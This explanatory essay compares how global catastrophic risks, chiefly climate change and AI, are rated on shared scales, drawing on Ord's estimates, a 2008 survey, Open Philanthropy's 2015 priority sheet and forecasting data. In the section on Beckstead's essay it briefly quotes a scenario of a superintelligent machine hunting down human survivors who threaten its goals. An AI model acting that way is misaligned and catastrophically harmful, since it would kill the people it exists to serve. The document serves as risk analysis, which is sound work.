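# Risk-comparison tables for global catastrophic risks: rating climate change and AI on one scale

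## What a risk-comparison table is and what it is for

A risk-comparison table lists several large dangers, one per row, and rates them on the same scales. The rows might be climate change, nuclear war, pandemics from deliberately altered pathogens, and artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals conflict with human ones. The columns usually show likelihood and some measure of severity, and a table for donors often adds how much their money could achieve. Foundations consult these tables when they divide a budget, and researchers consult them when they choose what to study.

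Climate change and AI are hard to compare on one scale because the dangers have so little in common. Climate scientists have a long temperature record and detailed physical models, but there is no record of AI systems taking control of a society, because it has never happened. Anyone who puts a figure for each in the same column has already decided what counts as the event, how bad it has to be and what kind of evidence is acceptable. Readers can't tell from the figures alone how those decisions were made.

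### The basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, but definitions differ on how serious the harm must be. The definition that Congress added to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* in 2022 covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without specifying how much harm that means. Forecasters need a measurable threshold, and they often use the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A pandemic that killed a billion people in two years would meet that threshold. Covid-19 would not, since it killed more than 25 million people, or about 0.3% of the world's population, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024).

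An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Ord counts three forms: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Congress's definition includes only extinction. Suppose a nuclear war killed two billion people and the survivors rebuilt over the next few centuries. This would be a global catastrophe by any definition, but it would not meet any of these definitions of an existential one, so a table of existential risks would not count it.

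A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, given as a probability or as a graded phrase such as "very unlikely". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, distinguish this subjective notion of probability from the frequentist one, which rests on how often an event has occurred. For asteroids, something close to a frequency is available. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, cites Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate, based on the history of impacts on the moon, that the chance of an extinction-size strike in the next century is about 1 in 300 million. For AI there is no comparable record of past events. Ord's 10% credence for AI is the product of two judgements, which Ord explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and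 humanity’s potential futures*: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

The other two terms concern what anyone could do about a risk. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Wiblin and colleagues note from Ord's book that no method so far devised for deflecting asteroids would work on one big enough to cause human extinction. Doubling the budget for those methods would therefore remove very little of that risk. Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem already receives (its opposite is crowdedness). The standard illustration is the Biological Weapons Convention, a global treaty which in 2020 had four employees and, Wiblin and colleagues report, a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

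### Who makes such tables

Some tables start as a funder's working sheet, such as the one that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, published in March 2015. Others come from forecasting tournaments such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 2022 law that defined the terms also ordered a federal assessment, and RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) compares AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It includes estimates of likelihood and consequences where the researchers thought this feasible.

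The easiest kind of table to understand is one author's list, and the best known is in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord gave a best guess at the chance that each of about a dozen dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord put unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each, and stellar explosions, the lowest, at 1 in a billion. Ord's total for all the dangers was 1 in 6.

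Ord claims little precision for these numbers. They are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and the caption to the table warns that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The two statements amount to nearly the same thing, as a reader of the list pointed out. If Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, then the furthest a figure could lie from its unrounded value is the square root of ten, about 3.16. (The 1 in 30 is a half-step on that scale, so the rounding was a little finer in places.)

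A factor of three changes the order of some risks but not others. Dividing the AI estimate by three and multiplying the climate change estimate by three still leaves AI about eleven times as likely, at 1 in 30 against 3 in 1,000. The same adjustment to AI and engineered pandemics reverses their order. So on Ord's own terms, the list firmly supports ranking AI above climate change, but gives much weaker support for ranking it above pandemics.

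Michael Aird, a researcher who worked with Convergence Analysis, thought an uncertainty of only a factor of three was surprisingly confident. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) argues that such estimates may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after a decade of study. For AI the error could lie mostly in one direction, since a risk of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. Ord has not revised the figures. In 2024 Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but that none of the four main risks had moved enough to matter at this level of rounding. The table therefore still gives climate change and nuclear war the same figure, although Ord's view of both has changed.

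A survey collects guesses from many people instead of one. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports how likely participants at an Oxford conference thought various disasters were before 2100. For most dangers, they gave estimates for three levels of severity: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. How the risks compare depends heavily on the level. The median estimates were 60%, 5% and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic, and 10%, 5% and 5% for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). The participants thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill at least a million people, about equally likely to kill at least a billion, and one-hundredth as likely to kill everyone.

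The table had no row for climate change. Several participants proposed climate-induced disasters when the organisers invited additions, but by then nobody could rate them. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", both because of the usual biases and because they had left out blank answers. Some of those blanks may have meant zero, in which case the medians are too high.

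Set beside Ord's list, the extinction column looks like this:

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years of 2020 | Sandberg and Bostrom: human extinction before 2100 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no row |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| All risks together | about 17% | 19% |

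The totals almost match, but this is weak confirmation at best, because the two columns cover different events over different periods. Their estimates for individual risks also differ sharply: the risk from AI is a hundred times the risk from nuclear war in Ord's column and five times in the other.

The last kind of table is a collection of other people's estimates. Aird (2020) built a public spreadsheet of every estimate Aird could find of existential risk, or something close to it, with columns for who made each estimate, when, what it was for, and its source. According to *Databases of existential risk estimates*, a guide from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the spreadsheet combined the studies that Beard, Rowe and Fox had reviewed with estimates from elsewhere. The figures for AI range from James Fodor's 0.05%, which covers only one route to disaster, to Buck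 Shlegeris's 50%, a thousandfold spread. Some contributors put very little weight on their own numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a 10% figure "kind of a random number".

Aird's main warning is that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people behind them had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. Ten estimates of 5% make a strong case if each person worked from separate evidence, but they may add almost nothing to the 2008 survey if all ten people read it first. The warning was still on the front sheet at Aird's last update in May 2023. Aird also offered a second spreadsheet with the questions but no answers, so that people could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. This helps only people who have not already seen the well-known estimates, and by 2020 most people interested in the subject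 had.

### How the numbers arise, and what people do with them

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They graded each method behind the claims for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use by a small research group, and usefulness of results. No method scored well on all four. Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases, which researchers have used for climate change, pandemics and asteroids, scored high on everything except ease of use, where they scored very low. One person's opinion was easy to produce but scored low or very low on handling uncertainty and on usefulness. Surveys that simply average opinions scored somewhat better on rigour than a single opinion.

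Almost half the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion. A more formal method does not guarantee agreement, though. Beard and colleagues describe two research teams that applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza and got answers that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, in which experts give their probabilities, see one another's reasons, and then revise. The classic version is the Delphi technique, developed by the research organisation RAND in the 1950s, in which experts answer anonymously over two or more rounds.

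How good a number has to be depends on its purpose. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, an earlier working paper (Rowe and Beard, 2018), distinguishes three purposes. The most demanding is prediction for weighing costs against benefits, because the result depends directly on the size of the probability. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the existential risk from climate change. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, but that estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 1 in 30,000 to 3 in 10,000. That ninefold range could easily decide whether the programme is worth funding. An insurer would have the same problem.

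To set priorities, a policymaker who only wants to know which of two catastrophes is more probable doesn't need an accurate figure for either, provided the errors are smaller than the gap between the figures. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* recommends reading Ord's list as a ranking, since the individual values can't be checked. That seems sensible for one person's list, but it is less safe when comparing figures from several people. Fodor's figure for AI is lower than Ord's figure for climate change, so a reader who combined those two would rank climate change above AI, reversing Ord's order.

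Coordination requires the least from a risk estimate. People who disagree about the exact risk may still accept a common upper or lower bound, and Rowe and Beard think this can be enough for those people to agree that the danger matters and get on with other work. For example, a group could use "at least 1 in 1,000" as a placeholder for the risk from AI without any member believing that this is the actual probability.

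A number produced for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change used a figure for the chance of human extinction to help set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. Others have since cited the figure as an estimate of extinction risk. Aird left it out of the database, reasoning that Stern had never meant it as such an estimate.

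Some critics would rule out the demanding uses altogether, at least for AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful to policymakers. This objection looks strong against a cost-benefit calculation that rests on a single AI figure, because estimates differ by a factor of a thousand and there are no past cases to test forecasters against. It has less force against a modest agreement that a risk deserves some attention. Seth Baum, a risk analyst, argues in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that good risk analysis includes knowing when a careful estimate is worth the effort and when a decision does not need one.

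Funders also need to know how tractable and neglected each risk is, and better probabilities would not show this. Ord's list estimates how likely each catastrophe is but has no columns for tractability or neglectedness. It puts both climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. A donor choosing between the two would also want to know that, as Ord reports, the MacArthur Foundation alone used to supply about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and that when it withdrew, experts had to leave the field for other careers.

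## A worked case: Open Philanthropy's 2015 table

Open Philanthropy made its March 2015 table to decide where to spend money, so the staff rated what a donor could still do about each risk as well as how likely it was. Open Philanthropy was then a project within GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. It later became a separate organisation, now called Coefficient Giving. The staff published much of their reasoning as they went along, including a disagreement about AI.

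### Short investigations and a shortlist

The staff started with what they called shallow investigations, brief looks at an area to help them decide what to research further. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), which covered the field as a whole, rested mainly on two conversations from the autumn of 2013, one with Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and one with Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The staff called their work "rather cursory". They knew of no reliable estimate of the overall risk, and they guessed, with "very limited confidence", that new technologies posed more danger than nature did.

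The staff had some figures for natural risks. Five mass extinctions in about 540 million years come to roughly one every 100 million years, or a chance of about one in a million per century. They could readily believe a rate ten or even a hundred times higher or lower.

By June 2014 they had published shallow investigations of seven risks: climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons) and geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids). They had also looked more deeply at geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger (2014) used this work to draw up a shortlist for funding, in order of preference: biosecurity, geoengineering research and governance,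 and AI.

Berger left natural risks off the list because they looked small. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. Its survival therefore suggests that the natural risk is lower than that. Berger acknowledged that this argument is weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived can make it. The risk from asteroids can be calculated more directly. An impact large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe has a chance of about 1 in 700,000 per year, or 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had already tracked 93% of the asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining 7% leave a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per century.

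No such calculation was possible for the three areas on the shortlist. Berger thought they had more potential for the most extreme harm than anything else the staff had examined except nuclear weapons, and that philanthropists paid them very little attention. Berger called the risk of such harm over the next 50 to 100 years "very difficult to quantify, but potentially reasonably high (1%+)". This was a guess, and it gave the same minimum for all three areas, so it could not be used to rank them. The 1% minimum was about a thousand times Berger's figure for asteroids. If anything, that understates the gap, because the asteroid figure covered any possible global catastrophe, while the 1% covered only harm extreme enough to change civilisation's long-term course.

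Climate change missed the shortlist largely because philanthropists already spent so much on it. Berger's impression was that American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, while no other global catastrophic risk got more than single-digit millions. Geoengineering research received about $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments. Part of the case for that research was that climate change could turn out much worse than scientists expected. Berger therefore separated out geoengineering research, which few donors funded, without dismissing climate change as a threat.

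The shortlist came from a fairly narrow circle. Berger wrote that most people who compared catastrophic risks seemed to have connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and that GiveWell had strong ties to it. Aird's later warning about estimates that are not independent applies here too. The staff also chose many of the causes they investigated because they already suspected that other donors were neglecting them, or because someone in their network had suggested an idea.

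### The split over AI

The staff agreed less on AI than on the other two areas. They had not yet written up their investigation of it, and Berger was not confident that AI belonged above some of the risks left off the list.

Berger was inclined to defer to most academic AI researchers, who did not seem to see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. Many of them did want to prepare for accidents in crucial systems and for crime that used AI, but Berger did not regard these as global catastrophic risks. AI stayed on the shortlist partly because Berger had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported this lack of concern, and thought it could be worth paying for one even if it confirmed that the researchers were right. Berger also guessed that AI would get less money than the other two areas.

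In a note he added to Berger's post, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, rated AI as more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He agreed that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little preparation worth doing yet, but he thought the stakes were large enough to justify the work even if it had a fairly low probability of making a difference. He also thought the experts' inactivity might have two explanations. They might have been justifiably confident that nobody needed to act yet, or they might have been failing to act despite a reasonable possibility that it would help. He guessed that they were failing to act.

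Neither of them gave a separate probability for an AI catastrophe. They disagreed about how far to trust the experts and how small a chance of helping is still worth funding, so a more precise forecast would probably have resolved only part of the dispute. The sheet they later published has one cell for each judgement and nowhere to record disagreement among the staff.

In October 2014 the staff still favoured biosecurity and geoengineering, which *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) named as the top contenders. The update described AI as still under investigation, and an early public version of the spreadsheet accompanied it. By then Berger had moved to US policy, and Howie Lempel was leading the work on catastrophic risks.

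The staff's view of AI changed in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on the subject. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, the post that introduced the March 2015 sheet, calls the conference "a major update". An open letter that followed persuaded the staff that a wide variety of relevant experts saw real risks on which useful research could already begin. This addressed Berger's reason for caution, that most experts seemed unconcerned. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research.

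### The sheet of March 2015

The sheet had 14 rows and 15 columns. The columns were:

- the cause, its priority number (1 was the highest), the staff's goal, a link, and whether they planned to publish more
- an overall informal assessment of the risk level, relative to the other rows
- an overall informal assessment of the opportunities for philanthropy to reduce the risk further
- the need for a full-time specialist
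- a highest-damage scenario, its likelihood over the next 100 years, and the likelihood and magnitude of a global catastrophe if it took place
- a less extreme "high-damage" scenario, with the same two ratings
- possible interventions that nobody was already funding

The rows for climate change, AI and geoengineering compare as follows in a surviving copy:

| | Climate change (other than geoengineering) | AI | Geoengineering research and governance |
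|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-damage scenario | War or other major instability after disastrous climate change | An extremely powerful AI agent with misaligned values | War or other major instability after one country uses geoengineering alone, or after catastrophic climate change |
| Its likelihood over 100 years | "Highly uncertain, somewhat conjunctive, but plausible" | "Highly uncertain but plausible" | "Highly uncertain, somewhat conjunctive, but plausible" |
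| High-damage scenario | Major damage to agriculture, or refugees from rising water | Use of extremely powerful AI to disrupt geopolitics | Climatic effects of climate change or of geoengineering |
| Its likelihood over 100 years | "Relatively likely" | "Highly uncertain but quite plausible" | "Very likely" |
| Overall risk | Medium-high | High | Medium-high |
| Opportunities | Not many suitable ones left | Highly uncertain | Possibly very strong, pending research |
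| Priority | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When a reader asked what "somewhat conjunctive" meant, Karnofsky explained in the comments under the GiveWell post that it describes a scenario that requires more than one fairly specific event, which makes it less likely, all else equal. Karnofsky added that for the most uncertain scenarios, this was most of the information the staff had for judging which were more likely.

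The staff did not rank priorities by likelihood. The climate and geoengineering rows have the same likelihood phrase for the worst scenario and the same overall risk. The scenarios also overlap, since a war after catastrophic climate change would count under both. Yet the staff gave geoengineering priority 2 and climate change priority 4. They gave antibiotic resistance priority 5, although its worst scenario, a complete failure of antibiotics, has the same likelihood phrase as misaligned AI.

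Climate change and geoengineering differ in what a donor could add. For climate change, the staff listed clean technology, preparations for a warmer world, and work toward carbon pricing, all of which they described as "generally highly funded already". They noted very little funding for geoengineering.

Opportunities alone did not set the order either. The staff saw "relatively strong opportunities" in both geomagnetic storms and antibiotic resistance, but gave storms priority 2. They rated the overall risk from antibiotic resistance as low, and Berger had pointed out in 2014 that humanity survived without antibiotics until about 1940. Nuclear weapons and climate change have identical entries for overall risk, opportunities and need for a specialist, but their priorities are 3 and 4. The interventions column may explain the difference, because some experts had told the staff that certain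 work on nuclear policy in the United States was underfunded. The sheet contains no formula for turning the ratings into priorities.

The priority numbers were partly a work plan. Open Philanthropy wanted to be in the late stages of at least one "big bet" within six months, meaning a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire. Biosecurity came first partly because it suited a specialist so well. The staff put a cause at the next level if it posed a substantial threat and offered a strong possibility of useful work that nobody was funding, but was not yet a good fit for full-time attention. They ranked risks lower if they were highly unlikely to disrupt civilisation within a century, or if they left a donor less useful work to do. Climate change had an overall risk of medium-high, so it presumably ranked lower for the second reason. Its priority of 4 described what Open Philanthropy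 planned to do next, but readers can easily mistake it for a rating of how dangerous climate change is.

### The reader's question about climate change

In an online discussion of a later GiveWell essay, one reader was puzzled by the climate row and asked whether anyone else thought climate change had too little priority, given that its worst scenario was about as likely as AI's. Someone replied that climate change was a very crowded field, with so much research already going into clean energy that a little more would not be very valuable. They thought geoengineering was much less crowded and the only cost-effective way to work on climate change, but admitted they had not really researched the question.

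This reply explains well why climate change ranked below geoengineering on the sheet, but it addresses the reader's comparison with AI less fully. Musk's $10 million had left the staff unsure how crowded AI was, and their goal was only to monitor it. They also rated the opportunities in AI as highly uncertain, so its place at priority 2 seems to have depended more on its high risk rating than on any particular grant. Still, one commitment of $10 million was small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American philanthropists were spending on climate change every year.

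The comparison may also contain a mistake. According to the comment, the AI row had the same phrase as the climate row, "Highly uncertain, somewhat conjunctive, but plausible". The words "somewhat conjunctive" do not appear in the AI row of the surviving copy. The staff may have edited the online sheet after the reader saw it, or the reader may have taken the phrase from the wrong row. The comment also quotes the climate row's entry on opportunities with one extra word, which would fit either explanation.

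If the surviving copy has the original wording, the staff thought the worst climate scenario was somewhat less likely than the worst AI scenario, at least by Karnofsky's rule about conjunctive events. This makes the climate row a little less puzzling, but it can't explain the difference in priority, because the geoengineering row has the same flag and still ranks level with AI.

### Two columns with nearly the same entries

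The column after the likelihood of the worst scenario, headed "Likelihood and magnitude of global catastrophe if highest-damage scenario takes place", should have helped with the comparison, because a funder needs that information. Suppose a war following climate change had a 10% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe. The chance of a global catastrophe by that route would be 1%. If misaligned AI were also 10% likely but would lead to catastrophe in 80% of cases, the chance would be 8%, eight times as high for an equally likely scenario.

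The entries in the surviving copy don't provide this information. Twelve rows have ratings in both columns. In five, including climate change, AI and geoengineering, the two entries are identical. In four others, they differ slightly in wording but express much the same judgement. In the remaining three, the second entry is a little stronger, as in the nuclear row, where "somewhat plausible" becomes "plausible".

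The asteroid row shows most clearly that the second column does not rate what would follow from the scenario. The worst scenario in that row is an impact by an object more than 10 kilometres wide, and the entry for a global catastrophe if this happened is "Extremely unlikely, with relatively high certainty". But an object that size, comparable to the one most scientists think killed the dinosaurs, would be close to certain to cause a global catastrophe if it hit. "Extremely unlikely" makes sense only as a description of the impact itself. The matching column for less extreme scenarios has the same problem. For natural pandemics, the entry is a chance of more than 50% "for some major natural pandemic in next 100 years", which is again the chance of the event.

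Perhaps the staff rewrote the likelihood ratings in more uniform language and left them under the wrong heading. In any case, the sheet has no separate rating of how bad each scenario would be, which is where climate change and AI differ most. A war after disastrous climate change might stay within one region or involve most of the world. An extremely powerful agent with misaligned values is, as described, much closer to a global catastrophe. The overall ratings, high for AI and medium-high for climate change, may reflect this difference, but readers of the March sheet have to infer it.

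The staff dropped these columns within six months. In September, *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky 2015) announced a revised sheet with ratings for two levels of severity. The levels came from GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, an August 2015 essay by Nick Beckstead, who had joined the staff. A Level 1 event kills hundreds of millions of people, and a Level 2 event causes human extinction.

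In the revised sheet, AI is high at both levels, while climate change is medium-high at Level 1 and medium at Level 2. The staff explained that most of the climate risk comes from extreme wars, and that even these would be hard to connect directly to extinction. This would have answered the puzzled reader better than the original likelihood phrases did. The staff thought AI was more likely than climate change to cause the worst outcome, and that climate change left them fewer useful things to fund.

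### What the funder chose afterwards

AI rose quickly among Open Philanthropy's priorities after March 2015. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's research programme, which Musk's money had started. In March the staff had seen little need for a full-time AI specialist because so few people worked in the field. By September, Karnofsky reported that interest and the number of projects were growing and that the area might need a specialist. The field's growth gave Open Philanthropy more to fund, although judged by crowdedness alone, Musk's gift would have made AI a less attractive cause.

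Geoengineering kept its priority number in the revised sheet, but the staff added that it was "unlikely to be a priority in the near term". Climate change stayed at 4 with the same note.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* gave AI much more staff time, with Daniel Dewey assigned full time and Beckstead also contributing significant time. It also set an expectation of at least $10 million in biosecurity grants. By March 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) named two focus areas, biosecurity and advanced AI, the only two rows that staff had rated "High" for overall risk a year earlier. The priority numbers predicted the focus areas less well, since AI was the only one of the four rows at priority 2 to become one.

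Climate change did not return as a separate focus area. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed four areas under global catastrophic risks on its website: biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, forecasting, work to build up the field, and potential risks from advanced AI.

The sums have since grown far beyond anything the staff discussed in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the following commitments:

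| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | more than $150 million by about September |

In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also wants more organisations to support, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start them.

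Coefficient Giving says the main reason for the increase is that AI powerful enough to transform society could arrive within the next few years. It also expects much more philanthropic money to enter the field, and wants organisations in the field to be ready to use it. Both are reasons to spend quickly on AI that do not depend on a new comparison with climate change. The spending also does not show that the 2015 ratings were right, because a funder can commit a billion dollars to a risk it has misjudged.

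Catastrophic risks are still only part of what the organisation funds. It has committed $1 billion for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, which concentrate on global health (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). AI safety is on track to receive at least as much, although Berger had expected it to receive less than biosecurity or geoengineering.

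## Defining the rows: which event, how severe, by when

The reader who compared climate change with AI on the 2015 sheet was looking at the worst scenario in each row. In the less extreme scenarios in the same rows, by contrast, climate change looks like the more probable danger. The staff thought it "relatively likely" (more than 20%) that climate change would badly damage farming or drive people from flooded coasts, but called the use of AI to disrupt geopolitics "highly uncertain but quite plausible".

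Before anyone can rate a row, its author has to decide which events count, how much harm they must do, and by what date. The author also has to decide whether to include harm that a risk causes indirectly by making another risk worse. Any of these choices can change how two risks compare.

### Which events count

"AI" names a cause, which could lead to events of very different severity. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky separates misuse, accidents, and the wider effects of automation, such as lost jobs. He thought that misuse or an accident could be globally catastrophic, but that the effects of automation would probably come gradually and do less extreme damage. Someone thinking of lost jobs could give the AI row a high likelihood, even though job losses do not belong in a table of catastrophes.

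Ord's row is narrower, covering only "unaligned AI", but its limits are still unclear. Ord also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future that AI systems control, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* could not establish whether the 1 in 10 includes them. Including such scenarios could double an estimate. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6% if, by 2070, someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board. Adding other AGI-related catastrophes, such as those in which AI worsens another existential risk, brings the figure to about 12%.

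The climate row has a similar problem. Open Philanthropy gave geoengineering its own row, but Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), a set of questions on a public forecasting website, combines it with climate change. A donor can't copy the combined forecast into either of Open Philanthropy's rows.

### How much harm

Thresholds for a global catastrophe vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that Bostrom and Cirkovic proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population. That is about 800 million people, eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure for deaths.

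Several events since 1914 meet the lower threshold: both world wars, the 1918 influenza and Covid-19. Among the disasters that Beckstead listed in the 2015 essay for GiveWell, the only candidate for the higher threshold, 10%, is the Black Death, which killed somewhere between 17% and 45% of humanity. A forecaster who uses the lower threshold can therefore start from how often such events happen, while one who uses the higher threshold has almost no past cases to count.

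Two risks can have the same rating at one threshold and different ratings at another. In a revised sheet published in September 2015, GiveWell staff rated nuclear weapons "High" for Level 1 (hundreds of millions of deaths), the same as AI, but "Medium" for Level 2 (extinction), lower than AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Five billion deaths would still leave about three billion people alive, and other modellers expect less smoke and a milder effect on the climate.

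The staff's ratings compare risks within a level, so they can't be compared across levels. Food security is rated "Medium-low" at Level 1 and "Medium" at Level 2. If these ratings were probabilities, the increase would make no sense, because any event that kills everyone also kills hundreds of millions.

### Beckstead's argument for counting both levels

Beckstead's essay starts from the premise, common among people who work on extinction, that what matters most is whether humanity achieves its long-run potential. Some of them conclude that almost all effort should go into preventing extinction, because humanity would eventually recover from anything less. Beckstead associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. On this view, a table needs only a Level 2 column, and climate change will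 rank low in it.

Beckstead accepted the premise but was not confident about the recovery. Most scientific and social progress has come in the last few centuries, and historians don't agree on why. David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass on enough knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution in Europe had needed an unusual scientific culture, without which nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe that destroyed this culture might end such progress for good. Past disasters give little reason for confidence, because the Black Death came before the rapid progress began, and the later disasters on Beckstead's list seem to have killed less than 5% of humanity.

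The essay also describes how the damage might last. A catastrophe that hit the few regions strong in science could stall research for decades, and in that time another disaster could cause human extinction, or an authoritarian regime could make its power permanent. Survivors might also handle dangerous technology worse than people would today. Beckstead thought AI was more likely to be misaligned if less careful scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world.

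The case for counting both levels depends on multiplying two probabilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, and a 10% chance that civilisation never fully recovers from it. The chance of permanent loss by this route is 0.5%. If the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone is 0.1%, the less severe pandemic is the bigger threat to the long-run future. But if the chance of never fully recovering is 0.1% rather than 10%, the chance of permanent loss by this route falls to 0.005%, and extinction matters far more. Beckstead guessed only that recovery was "significantly more likely than not", which is compatible with a wide range of answers.

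Beckstead also considered whether a catastrophe might improve humanity's prospects, by frightening survivors into preparing for worse or by delaying dangerous technologies until society was more mature. Beckstead wrote that people often cite the 1918 influenza when arguing for pandemic preparation, but that it seems to have done much less to warn anyone about nuclear weapons. Beckstead also doubted that people could prepare well for a technology decades ahead, and admitted that the overall judgement would be hard to justify formally.

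AI may be the exception because an AI catastrophe might not stop at hundreds of millions of deaths. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that enough people could survive a nuclear war or most other disasters, for instance in stocked bunkers, but that a superintelligent machine could seek out survivors who threatened its goals. If so, extinction may be about as likely as a lesser AI catastrophe, and a Level 1 column would add much less to the AI row than to the others. Beckstead was not sure of this either. AI misuse was arguably more likely than extinction by a misaligned agent, but Beckstead called that the most debatable of the essay's comparisons.

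### From forecasts to extinction probabilities

Metaculus forecasts let readers compare climate change and AI at different thresholds. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks about a fall of that size within any five-year period. Other questions in the series cover what would cause such a catastrophe and whether it would reduce the population by at least 95%.

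In 2022 Vasco Grilo turned the forecasts into extinction probabilities. The calculation has three steps:

1. Forecasters gave a 32% chance of a 10% loss from any cause. If one happened, they gave a 30% chance that AI would be the cause and a 5% chance that it would be climate change or geoengineering. Multiplying gives 9.6% for AI and 1.6% for climate.
2. They thought an AI catastrophe had a 75% chance of reaching a 95% loss, and a climate catastrophe a 1% chance. This gives 7.2% and 0.016%.
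3. Grilo then estimated the chance that the survivors would die out, using guesses by Luisa Rodriguez about how people would cope after different disasters. For climate change, this chance was about 37% after a loss of more than 95% and 0.3% after a smaller catastrophe.

| Threshold this century | AI | Climate change or geoengineering | AI divided by climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die | 9.6% | 1.6% | 6 |
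| At least 95% die | 7.2% | 0.016% | 450 |
| Extinction | 2.84% | 0.0106% | about 270 |

The gap widens 75-fold from the first row to the second because the forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was 75 times as likely as a climate one to escalate to near-extinction. It then narrows a little, because over 40% of the extinction risk from climate comes from catastrophes that kill between 10% and 95% of people, after which the survivors die out. Such cases add almost nothing to the extinction risk from AI.

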